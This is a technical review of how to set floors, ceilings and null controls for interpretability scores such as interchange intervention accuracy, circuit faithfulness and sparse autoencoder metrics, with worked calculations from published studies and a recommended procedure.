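Suppose that the proposed algorithm outputs a AND b, that both bits are uniformly random, and that the intervention swaps in a from the source. With a′ and b′ for the source's bits, the counterfactual answer is a′ AND b. Three explanations that say nothing about where the network stores a each score 75%:

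- Changing nothing gives a AND b. This is right whenever b is 0, and in half of the remaining cases, when a and a′ happen to match.
- Always answering 0 is right unless a′ and b are both 1.
- Copying the source's whole state gives a′ AND b′. This is right whenever a′ is 0, and in half of the remaining cases, when b and b′ happen to match.

An IIA of 80% is only 20% of the way from this 75% floor to a perfect score, since (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20.

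The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a real example, a small network that computes AND perfectly but has an IIA of 81.25%, or 0.25 on the corrected scale. Its weights imply that after a swap of a, the network outputs 1 only if the base and the source are both (1, 1), so the swap never turns a 0 into a 1.

| Intervention | IIA, all 16 pairs | Kappa | IIA, 4 pairs whose answer should change |
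|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 75% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Always answer 0 | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| Copy the whole state | 75% | 0.33 | 75% |
| Swap a in the 2022 network | 81% | 0.33 | 50% |

Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from independent answers, doesn't solve the problem. The base answer and the counterfactual answer are each 1 on a quarter of the pairs, so independent answers with those rates would agree 62.5% of the time. Changing nothing agrees 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. But the two answers are not independent, because both depend on b. A failed swap typically leaves the base answer in place, and that answer already reflects b, which is half of what the algorithm needs. Kappa also gives the 2022 network the same value as changing nothing.

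### What filtering does to the floors

Researchers can keep only the pairs whose answer should change. In the AND example, these are the four pairs where b is 1 and a differs from a′. The floors are then 0% for changing nothing, 50% for always answering 0 and 75% for copying the whole state. If scores are rescaled so that the floor is 0 and a perfect score is 1, an IIA of 80% on these pairs becomes 0.80 with the lowest floor but only 0.20 with the highest. The 2022 network scores 50%, the same as always answering 0.

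*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses input pairs whose counterfactual answer always differs from the original one. It reports how often the intervention produces the counterfactual answer, so an intervention that changes nothing scores zero by design.

On a task with two answers, this filter can miss a serious failure. An intervention that reverses every answer, whatever the source, would score 100% on the pairs the filter keeps and 25% on the full set. Detecting this failure requires pairs whose answer should stay the same.

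A stricter filter also removes pairs where the source's answer matches the counterfactual answer, so that copying the whole state scores zero too. In the AND example, this leaves one pair, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), and always answering 1 would score 100%. The filter works better for tasks with many possible answers.

Showing the model's answers avoids some of these difficulties. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model finds the largest of several numbers. It sorts the answers to 400 test pairs into categories with no intervention, with a whole layer's state copied at one position, and with the paper's own more specific intervention. Readers can then see whether a failed swap left the old answer, copied too much or produced something else.

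### A task where the floors coincide

The main experiment in the original DAS paper used a small network that computes whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. If equal and unequal pairs are equally common, swapping the left relation changes the answer half the time. All three floors are then 50%, and kappa would use the right chance level.

Geiger and colleagues reported raw IIA, but they balanced the two labels, so chance is 0.50 and the scores are easy to rescale to 0 at chance and 1 at perfect accuracy. In the network's first layer, DAS scored 1.00. The closest alignment with individual neurons scored 0.73, which rescales to 0.46, and a brute-force search over groups of neurons scored 0.60, which rescales to 0.20. In the last layer, DAS mostly scored about 0.50, which rescales to about zero. These figures are the best of three training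 runs, measured on training pairs, so they favor DAS somewhat.

The paper also compared rival algorithms, which can be a more demanding reference than any of the three floors. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word entails another, and 0.96 for a rival variable that records only which word appears. Both scores are far above the floor of 0.50. Geiger and colleagues then found they could split the supposed entailment variable into the identities of the two words.

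### Measured floors in the Alpaca study

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, measured a floor instead of deriving one. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lies between two bounds. They tested four algorithms with a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. They measured the floor by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. They used Alpaca's task accuracy, 0.85, as the ceiling because Alpaca makes mistakes that the proposed algorithms don't. The last column below follows from their figures.

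| Proposed algorithm | Highest IIA | Approximate floor | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Check both bounds separately | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Compare the price with the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Store the two bounds as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The floors differ because some of the four algorithms predict a changed answer more often than others. If swapping the midpoint rarely changes the right answer, an intervention can score decently by mostly leaving the base answer intact. Without this correction, 0.72 could look like partial success. The result may be even weaker than 0.48, because Wu and colleagues also report that always choosing the most frequent answer scores 66%. If that figure applies to the two weaker algorithms, they score 0.21 and 0.32.

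The highest IIA comes from a search over seven layers, many text positions and three training runs, while the floor is a typical value for random rotations. A fairer floor would be the highest score from an equally wide search with random rotations. The gap for the two boundary algorithms is probably too large for this change to matter. At one site, IIA for checking both bounds fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when Wu and colleagues used a random rotation.

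They also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, and IIA still reached 0.71. The floor for this score is closer to 0.50. The task is yes-or-no, so when the base answer is wrong, leaving it in place is correct whenever the algorithm predicts a change. They compare the score with task accuracy, which is too low a baseline because it is 0 on these prompts by construction.

### Changing one attribute and preserving the others

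IIA on its own doesn't show whether a swap changed only the intended variable. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Suppose researchers replace a model's "continent" feature for Paris with the one for Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of successful changes, the Iso score is the share of attributes successfully preserved, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

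An intervention that changes nothing gets an Iso score of 100% on prompts that the model answers correctly, and a Cause score close to 0% if the two entities rarely share the attribute, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. Huang and colleagues report raw scores, and some of their methods fall below this floor. The table shows results for Llama2-7B on entities and on prompt templates that the methods had not seen in training. Scores in brackets are rescaled from a floor of 50%.

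| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | 40.5% (−0.19) | 39.5% (−0.21) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% (−0.03) | 46.8% (−0.06) |
| DAS | 56.5% (0.13) | 57.3% (0.15) |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% (0.20) | 65.6% (0.31) |

Multi-task DAS does best because its training also penalizes changes to the other attributes, while ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target. The sparse autoencoder is also at a disadvantage because its imperfect reconstruction can itself disturb the model, so an intervention that uses it without swapping any features might score less than 50%.

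A perfect score may be impossible for any method. For instance, a city's country determines its continent, so a model might reasonably change its answer about the continent when researchers swap in a new country. The rescaled scores count such changes against the method, although the changes may reflect how the model organizes its knowledge. The separate Cause and Iso scores are more informative than their average, which can be the same for a method that does nothing and a method that changes everything.

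### Reference points in MIB

The causal-variable track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses only pairs in which the model answers both the base and the source input correctly. This prevents the model's ordinary mistakes from lowering IIA, but the floor still varies with how the benchmark builds its pairs.

In RAVEL, half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so changing nothing scores about 50%. Copying the whole state averages 46% to 52% over layers. In Gemma-2, DAS averages 57% for a city's country and 75% for its continent. These scores become 0.14 and 0.50 when rescaled so that the no-change floor is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

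The addition task has a lower floor of about 25%. The proposed variable is the carried one in sums such as 17 + 25. Half of the pairs are random, and swapping the carry changes the answer in about half of those. In the other half of the pairs, the answer always has to change. An intervention that changes nothing is therefore correct on about a quarter of all pairs. The methods reach 36% to 46% at their best layers in Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as "at chance". That description is fair if the standard is copying the whole state, which scores 36%, but the best methods score somewhat above both floors. Some of their lead may come from choosing the best layer.

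In a multiple-choice task, researchers try to separate the position of the correct option from the letter that labels it. The table gives the best layer for each method.

| Model | DAS | Copy the whole state | DAS rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 96% | 69% | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1 | 93% | 69% | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 96% | 95% | 0.20 |

DAS has the same IIA in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, but in Qwen-2.5 copying the whole state gives almost the same IIA. So DAS's score in Qwen-2.5 is weak evidence that it found something more specific than the whole state.

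For the answer letter itself, copying the whole state reaches 100% in all three models. This is expected because the correct answer is now the source's own answer, and the last layers at the final position carry little else that matters. In this case, copying the whole state is closer to a ceiling than a floor.

### When DAS beats the whole state

On pairs where the expected answer is the source's own, swapping part of the state can still score higher than swapping all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why. If researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can only have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one direction learned by DAS moved the model's judgment of a film review 2.98 times as far as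 swapping the whole state did, so the rest must have moved it back by about 1.98 times the whole-state effect.

Training DAS with cross-entropy favors such directions, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared. This is strong evidence that the excess came from the training objective rather than from a cleaner separation of the variable.

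The problem shows up only partly in IIA. At the final state before the output, DAS moved the logits further than replacing the whole state did in 1,103 cases. Its IIA was significantly higher in 555 of them, and in another 317 both methods scored 100%. Gains over DAS need the same scrutiny, including those in the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, where one team improved on MIB's baselines with low-dimensional and non-linear methods. However, a good method should beat replacing the whole state on pairs that require other variables to stay fixed.

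### Finding inputs where the algorithm works

Even with a suitable floor, an average IIA doesn't show which inputs the algorithm fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose looking for subsets of inputs, or buckets, on which the algorithm holds. They build a graph whose nodes are inputs, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the counterfactual answer. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

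In one test, GPT-2 small learned to compute (p AND q) OR r, where each condition was true half of the time. Li and colleagues tested whether one site stored the final answer and measured an IIA of about 78%. Always answering "true" would score 62.5%, so the IIA is about 0.41 on a scale where that floor is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. The main bucket contained mostly inputs where p AND q was false, for which the answer is just r. This suggests that the site stores only r. If it did, the expected IIA would be about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

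Each bucket needs its own floor. In the main bucket, the answer is true for about half of the inputs, so an IIA near 100% is well above the floor. In most of the remaining inputs, p AND q is true, which makes the answer true whatever r is. Swaps among these inputs also had a high IIA, but making no swap would have scored nearly 100% too.

The same problem affects Li and colleagues' test of a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. Multi-task DAS had an IIA of 14.3% overall but about 98% in buckets that consisted almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the output, so an intervention that does nothing would score just as well. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not capture language in general.

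Their test of how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves items from a list gives a more useful bucket. The proposed algorithm stores the position of the relevant group among ten. It worked mainly for the first three groups and the last one. A classifier that used only the group's position selected new inputs, on which IIA was 90%. If the four positions are equally common, an intervention that changes nothing would score about 25%, so the corrected score is 0.87. These inputs were not used in the search, so the result is unlikely to come from selecting pairs that succeeded by chance.

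## Random circuits, untrained models and other null controls

On a simple task with known answers, researchers can calculate what a worthless explanation would score. In most other cases, they have to measure that score by running the same evaluation on a null control, which is something that should not explain the model. The control's average score can serve as the floor. Some null controls, such as a random set of connections, are very easy to beat, while others score at least as high as a fully trained network.

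### Random circuits of the same size

The obvious control for a circuit is a random circuit of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether the proposed circuit is more faithful to the model than a share q of random circuits. The test samples random circuits and counts how many the proposed circuit beats. If it beats all 29 in a sample of 29, researchers can be 95% confident that it beats more than 90% of such circuits, because a circuit that beats only 90% would beat all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047.

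Researchers can make the test harder by raising q or by making the random circuits larger than the proposed one. But a large random circuit sometimes contains the whole proposed circuit and should then do about as well. If 5% of the random circuits contain it, q should be at most 95%.

Shi and colleagues also built a null control for single edges. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and measure how much the result changes. If removing one of the circuit's own edges changes the result less than removing a randomly added edge usually does, the circuit probably doesn't need that edge.

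"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" tested six circuits, two of them built into networks by hand. The four circuits found in trained transformers were "far from being random subnetworks", but none of them met all three of the paper's stricter criteria. For two circuits, removing 20% of the edges barely changed how well they approximated the model. So a circuit can easily beat random ones and still contain many edges it doesn't need.

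Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences against 100 random sets with the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets, although the weakest circuits recovered about three quarters of their model's accuracy and the best recovered nearly all of it. This control therefore does not distinguish better circuits from worse ones.

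One reason is that random edges rarely form connected paths. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B keep 2.8% of the edges on average, so a given chain of three edges has about a 1 in 46,000 chance of appearing in a random set of that size. Without such chains, information from the prompt can't reach the output. Even well-chosen edges can fail to connect. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, and at the same circuit sizes it recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Much of a circuit's lead over random edges may therefore come from simply being connected.

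The control also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Some keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in this study. This would raise the accuracy of random circuits too. A random 2.8% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B would include at least one edge from about 90% of the components, so running it this way would keep most of the model.

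Random edges were more informative in a narrower comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in the circuits for every group of words, which recovered 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges that the search had found for only one group raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1–3%. The improvement therefore did not come just from having more edges.

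### Random additions with matching structure

A random control is harder to beat when it has more in common with the explanation. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 candidates and chose 63 additions that made the published IOI circuit reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors. As a control, they compared these with random additions of matching structure.

| Version of the IOI circuit | Share of the model's errors reproduced |
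|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% |
| With a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% |
| With matched random additions | 17.3–41.3% (median 29.3%) |
| With the selected additions | 75.1% |

Adding the selected heads raises the share by 61 percentage points, and a typical random addition raises it by 15, so about a quarter of the gain would come from adding almost any heads of this kind. The rest is unlikely to be overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues chose the heads before measuring the gain on new prompts.

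An even harder control would assign the errors to prompts at random and then run the same search. This would show how many errors a search can reproduce when there is no pattern to find. The random additions don't show this because they were picked without a search.

### Untrained networks

An explanation that describes what a network has learned should score better than the same kind of explanation for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. In one set of random versions, each weight matrix kept the mean and variance it had after training. Another set used the models' actual weights from before training.

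To judge a feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses this description to predict whether highlighted words in other passages activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model. The trained network had a larger advantage in small models such as Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

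Heap and colleagues also tried an easier control. They kept the trained model but gave it a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had different vectors. Scores fell to about chance. The random networks show that consistent input vectors are enough for a high score, but if they had used only this control, Heap and colleagues might have concluded that the score detects learning.

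Loss recovered isn't informative here, because an untrained model predicts badly with or without the reconstruction. The variety of tokens that activate a feature was more informative. It increased in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks still activated on only one or a few tokens.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" decoder, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

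The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and RAVEL tests whether one fact about a city can be changed while preserving others. The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | about 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
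| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

The soft-frozen decoder is an imperfect null because it can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully trained autoencoder scores 0.29 when the floor is the soft-frozen decoder's explained variance and the ceiling is perfect reconstruction. It scores 0.64 when the frozen decoder is the floor instead.

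Sparse probing gives the strongest result against the standard measures. It picks the single feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it as a classifier. At one setting, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70. The version with a frozen encoder is the better control, because the test uses only the features' activations, which an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn. The frozen-encoder version scored 0.65, three quarters of the way from guessing (0.50) to the fully trained autoencoder's score.

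Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The frozen encoder's score also comes from picking the best feature, so it includes the effect of these chance matches, which a floor of 0.50 does not include.

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, and found that autoencoders could reconstruct these activations well while missing most of the features. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

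### Alignment maps that fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible map, a small invertible neural network. They tested whether Pythia models represent the order of the names in IOI prompts. IIA reached 100% on held-out data even when the language model had random weights.

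They also proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost any network with any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each input produces different activations and that every answer can be produced by some activation. The map can then identify the inputs from their activations, work out the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and choose an activation that produces it. The map therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments succeeded even with networks that could not.

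If an untrained network provides the floor, the floor and the ceiling are both 100%, so the normalized score is undefined. Raw IIA would not reveal this problem.

Rotations did much better against this control. They came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before Pythia-410M began to solve the task at about 3,000 steps. But Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies sometimes found above-chance scores in random networks with standard methods, so researchers can't assume that rotations will always pass this control.

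### Control tasks for probes

This problem came up earlier in a dispute about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it in all contexts. They argued that only the probe can learn such a task. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones and more selective.

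Selectivity subtracts control-task accuracy from task accuracy but does not divide by the remaining range. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe was 94.3% accurate on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task. Its selectivity was therefore 19.8 points out of a possible 25.5, or 0.78 on a normalized scale. This was the lowest selectivity of any probe tested, although the paper reports other evidence that the probe was the most selective. The paper also questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Activations usually record which word the model is reading, and a control label depends only on that word.

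*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for new words.

More recent controls preserve specific parts of the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and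 0.26 for the other, so they must detect something besides position.

### Predicting without looking inside

A different null control removes the interpretability tool and leaves everything else in place. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this control in an evaluation called CHIVE. They collected unexpected behaviors from language models, edited the prompts and measured how often each behavior then occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30.

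An AI predictor judges whether a given edit will change a behavior. Every version sees the transcript, and some can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words; and sparse autoencoders. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

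| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Opus with a sparse autoencoder scores −0.01 when the transcript-only predictor is the floor, but would score 0.62 if guessing were the floor. Changing the number of tool calls or the amount of text the tools could read made no significant difference for Opus.

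The tools' outputs contained relevant information. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder included hints of the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that changed a behavior and 30% of those that didn't. These hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001, so the predictor could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

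The result has a limited scope. The predictors could not use patching or other interventions, since these would come close to running the experiment being predicted. The behaviors also had causes in the prompt that researchers could isolate by editing it. The same kinds of tools have helped find hidden behaviors that researchers deliberately trained into models, where the tools can detect concepts absent from the prompt. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most interpretability case studies in system cards, the reports published with new models, lack a comparison with a transcript reader. They say that without one, it is generally unclear how much the tools contributed.

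### Subtracting the average or testing against the spread

Most null controls produce a range of scores. Let μ be their mean and σ their standard deviation. Researchers can use either or both:

S = (m − μ) / (c − μ)

z = (m − μ) / σ

S is the usual normalized score with the average null score as its floor, and it measures the size of an improvement. The z-score measures how unusual the result would be among the null scores. A percentile, the share of null scores that the explanation beats, also measures this, but without assuming that the null scores are normally distributed.

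S and z can give opposite impressions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of six attention heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles. The circuit has an AUROC of 0.953, while 200 random sets of six heads average 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125. With a perfect AUROC as the ceiling, S is 0.64, but z is only 0.67, which a quarter of random sets would beat if their scores followed a bell curve. The scores were in fact very uneven, with several above 0.93 and others below 0.65, so the researchers prefer a percentile. Because the network has only 16 heads, it would be feasible to test all 8,008 possible sets of six and get the circuit's exact rank.

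Conversely, a circuit can have a high z but a low S. Suppose random circuits average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the intact model scores 1, and the proposed circuit scores 0.05. Then z is 6 but S is 0.03, so the circuit is clearly better than random but explains almost nothing.

A null model can be good enough for subtracting an average and too crude for a test. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, make this point about models that read DNA. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. Researchers check whether the positions that an attribution method marks as important overlap with the known motif. For a motif of length L in a window of N positions, Han and Kim give the overlap expected by chance as

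L / (N − L + 1)

In Han and Kim's data, this value ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 transcription factors, so the same raw overlap can mean different things for different proteins. Real motifs cluster, which changes how much the overlap varies between sequences but, they argue, not its average. They therefore use the formula "as an origin, not as a test": they subtract the simple model's average but use shuffled DNA to judge significance.

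The average can also mislead. In their data, motifs tend to lie near the middle of the window, and allowing for this raises the chance level for the protein CTCF from 0.038 to 0.070. CTCF's corrected score barely changes, dropping from 0.57 to 0.56, but a raw overlap of 0.05 would be above the first chance level and below the second.

Testing against the spread of random controls also doesn't account for variation between training runs. For the protein GATA1, three runs gave corrected scores within 0.009 of one another. Two other runs scored about 0.17 lower, though the models' ability to classify DNA had barely changed.

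### Real structure in random networks

When an explanation scores no better than its null control, its defenders can argue that the control also contains real structure. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility for autoencoders trained on random networks. A random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input text, and an autoencoder may describe that structure accurately. For example, a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" can correctly describe a random network, because the network's activations do depend on the word.

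The same applies to random circuits, since they are parts of a trained model. In the jet classifier, many random sets of heads worked well, probably because the network stores the relevant information in several places. A proposed circuit that performs only as well as these random sets could still describe one real route through the network, but the result wouldn't support the claim that its particular heads are special.

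*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly interprets low selectivity as a sign that researchers can't tell what a probe has used. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

This reply defends the explanation by weakening its claim. If features are equally interpretable in trained and random networks, they may accurately describe what the activations contain, but their interpretability is not evidence that the network learned them. To support that stronger claim, researchers need a measure on which trained and random networks differ. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models that found such a difference, with autoencoders extracting much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

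## Recommended baselines for each kind of score

Researchers should choose a floor before they take measurements, because choosing one after seeing the results introduces bias. Reporting the raw values lets readers convert a score to a different floor, but it doesn't let them undo that bias.

### The procedure

1. State the claim. "These heads can do the task" needs a floor at no ability, while "these heads reproduce the model's answers" needs a floor at the agreement an outsider could reach. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, part of an online framework whose home page names no author, adds that researchers must define what they are looking for independently of the components their search returned.

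2. Fix the floor, the ceiling, the ablation, the test prompts and any pass mark. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further and requires researchers to register their prediction before they generate test data. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.5 percentage points on the agreement with correct answers that their enlarged IOI circuit could lose. It lost 0.41 points on the main held-out test but 0.85 on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts. Because they had set a limit, readers can see that the circuit failed the second test.

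3. Print m, f and c beside the normalized score.

4. Check the range c − f. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that marks a score as invalid if the range is close to zero or has the wrong sign. An error of 10% in the range causes an error of about 10% in 1 − S, so a reasonable rule is to normalize only if the range is at least ten times its standard error.

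5. Split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend making this split once and keeping it for every circuit, size and ablation.

6. Run the null control that could prove the claim wrong. Random circuits test whether the choice of components matters, and untrained networks test whether the explanation depends on anything the model learned.

7. Give an interval. Researchers can resample the prompts and recalculate m, f and c together each time, since the same prompts affect all three. The interval has to be wider if they watched the results come in or picked the best of several candidates.

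### Recommendations by score type

In the table, P marks entries that follow a published recommendation or established practice, and C marks entries based on calculations from published figures or worked examples.

| Score | Floor | Ceiling | Chance correction | Null control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0, with the empty circuit's value beside it (C) | Intact model (P) | None (C) | Random circuits of equal size (P) | Score above 1, or a narrow range (P) |
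| KL divergence | Empty circuit under the same ablation (P) | 0 (P) | None (C) | Random circuits of equal size (P) | Very high values on a few prompts (P) |
| Loss recovered | Token frequencies for the residual stream, mean ablation for one component (C) | Intact model (P) | None (C) | Autoencoder with a frozen random encoder (P) | Floor worse than a uniform guess (C) |
| Answer agreement | A rule that is always right (C) | 100% (C) | Agreement by stratum (P), informedness if there are two answers (C) | Constant bias towards the wrong answer (P) | Few model errors (P) |
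| Edge overlap | Random sets of equal size (P) | Repeated searches on one model (C) | Contained in the floor (C) | Random sets that favor high-scoring edges (P) | Tied scores at the cut-off (P) |
| IIA | Highest of no change, constant answer and whole-state copy (C) | Model's accuracy on the task (P) | Contained in the floor (C) | Same search on an untrained model (P) | Floor close to the ceiling (C) |

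For logit differences, a floor of zero means no preference between the two names, whichever ablation is used, and the empty circuit's value shows how much preference remains after the ablation. The intact model is the ceiling for both logit differences and loss recovered because it is what the explanation has to account for. No chance correction is necessary if each name is right as often as it is wrong, because a constant preference for one name then averages out. Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether its higher score comes only from its size. A normalized score above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference exceeds the intact model's, and a small gap between floor and ceiling makes the score sensitive to noise.

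Even with a fixed floor, the raw value depends on the ablation. Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which one component does the task and two others output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Under zero ablation, a circuit with the useful component and the −1 component scores 0. Removing the −1 component too raises the score to 1. Researchers should therefore report scores under at least two ablations, which CircuitKIT can do.

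KL divergence has no fixed worst value, so the empty circuit's divergence serves as the floor. The ceiling is 0, the value for identical outputs. The floor already accounts for what the model would predict without the details of the prompt, so a separate chance correction would count this twice. Random circuits serve the same purpose as for logit differences. A low average divergence can hide a few very high values.

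For loss recovered, predicting from token frequencies already gives the chance level, so the score needs no further correction. A floor worse than a uniform guess makes nearly any reconstruction look good. For an autoencoder trained on a single component, mean ablation of that component is a better floor than token frequencies, because a model with one MLP removed usually still predicts far better than token frequencies do. If mean ablation lowers the loss, researchers should report only the rise in loss. The frozen encoder shows how well an autoencoder can do without learning when its features should activate.

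A rule that always gives the correct answer is the floor for answer agreement because it contains no information about the model. It agrees with the model on 100% of the items the model gets right and 0% of the items it gets wrong, while an exact copy of the model would score 100% on both. Comparing a circuit with the constant-bias baseline tests whether the circuit reproduces the model's particular errors or just makes more errors. None of these comparisons is precise when the model makes few errors.

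The floor for edge overlap should be measured, because chance overlap can be very high. When Sheng and Fu repeated a search on the same network, the two results had a Jaccard index of 0.78–0.80 for groups of connections. In the network with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, random sets of the same size reached 0.75–0.77. Using the midpoints, the overlap between searches was only about 13% of the way from chance to 1. The overlap between repeated searches is a sensible ceiling for comparing two models, because two models can hardly be expected to overlap more than two searches on one of them. When the comparison is between the repeated searches themselves, the ceiling is 1. Random sets that favor high-scoring edges account for a method's general preferences. Ties can also change the score greatly. Breaking them at random lowered the overlap between Sheng and Fu's sets of attention heads from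 0.67 to 0.03.

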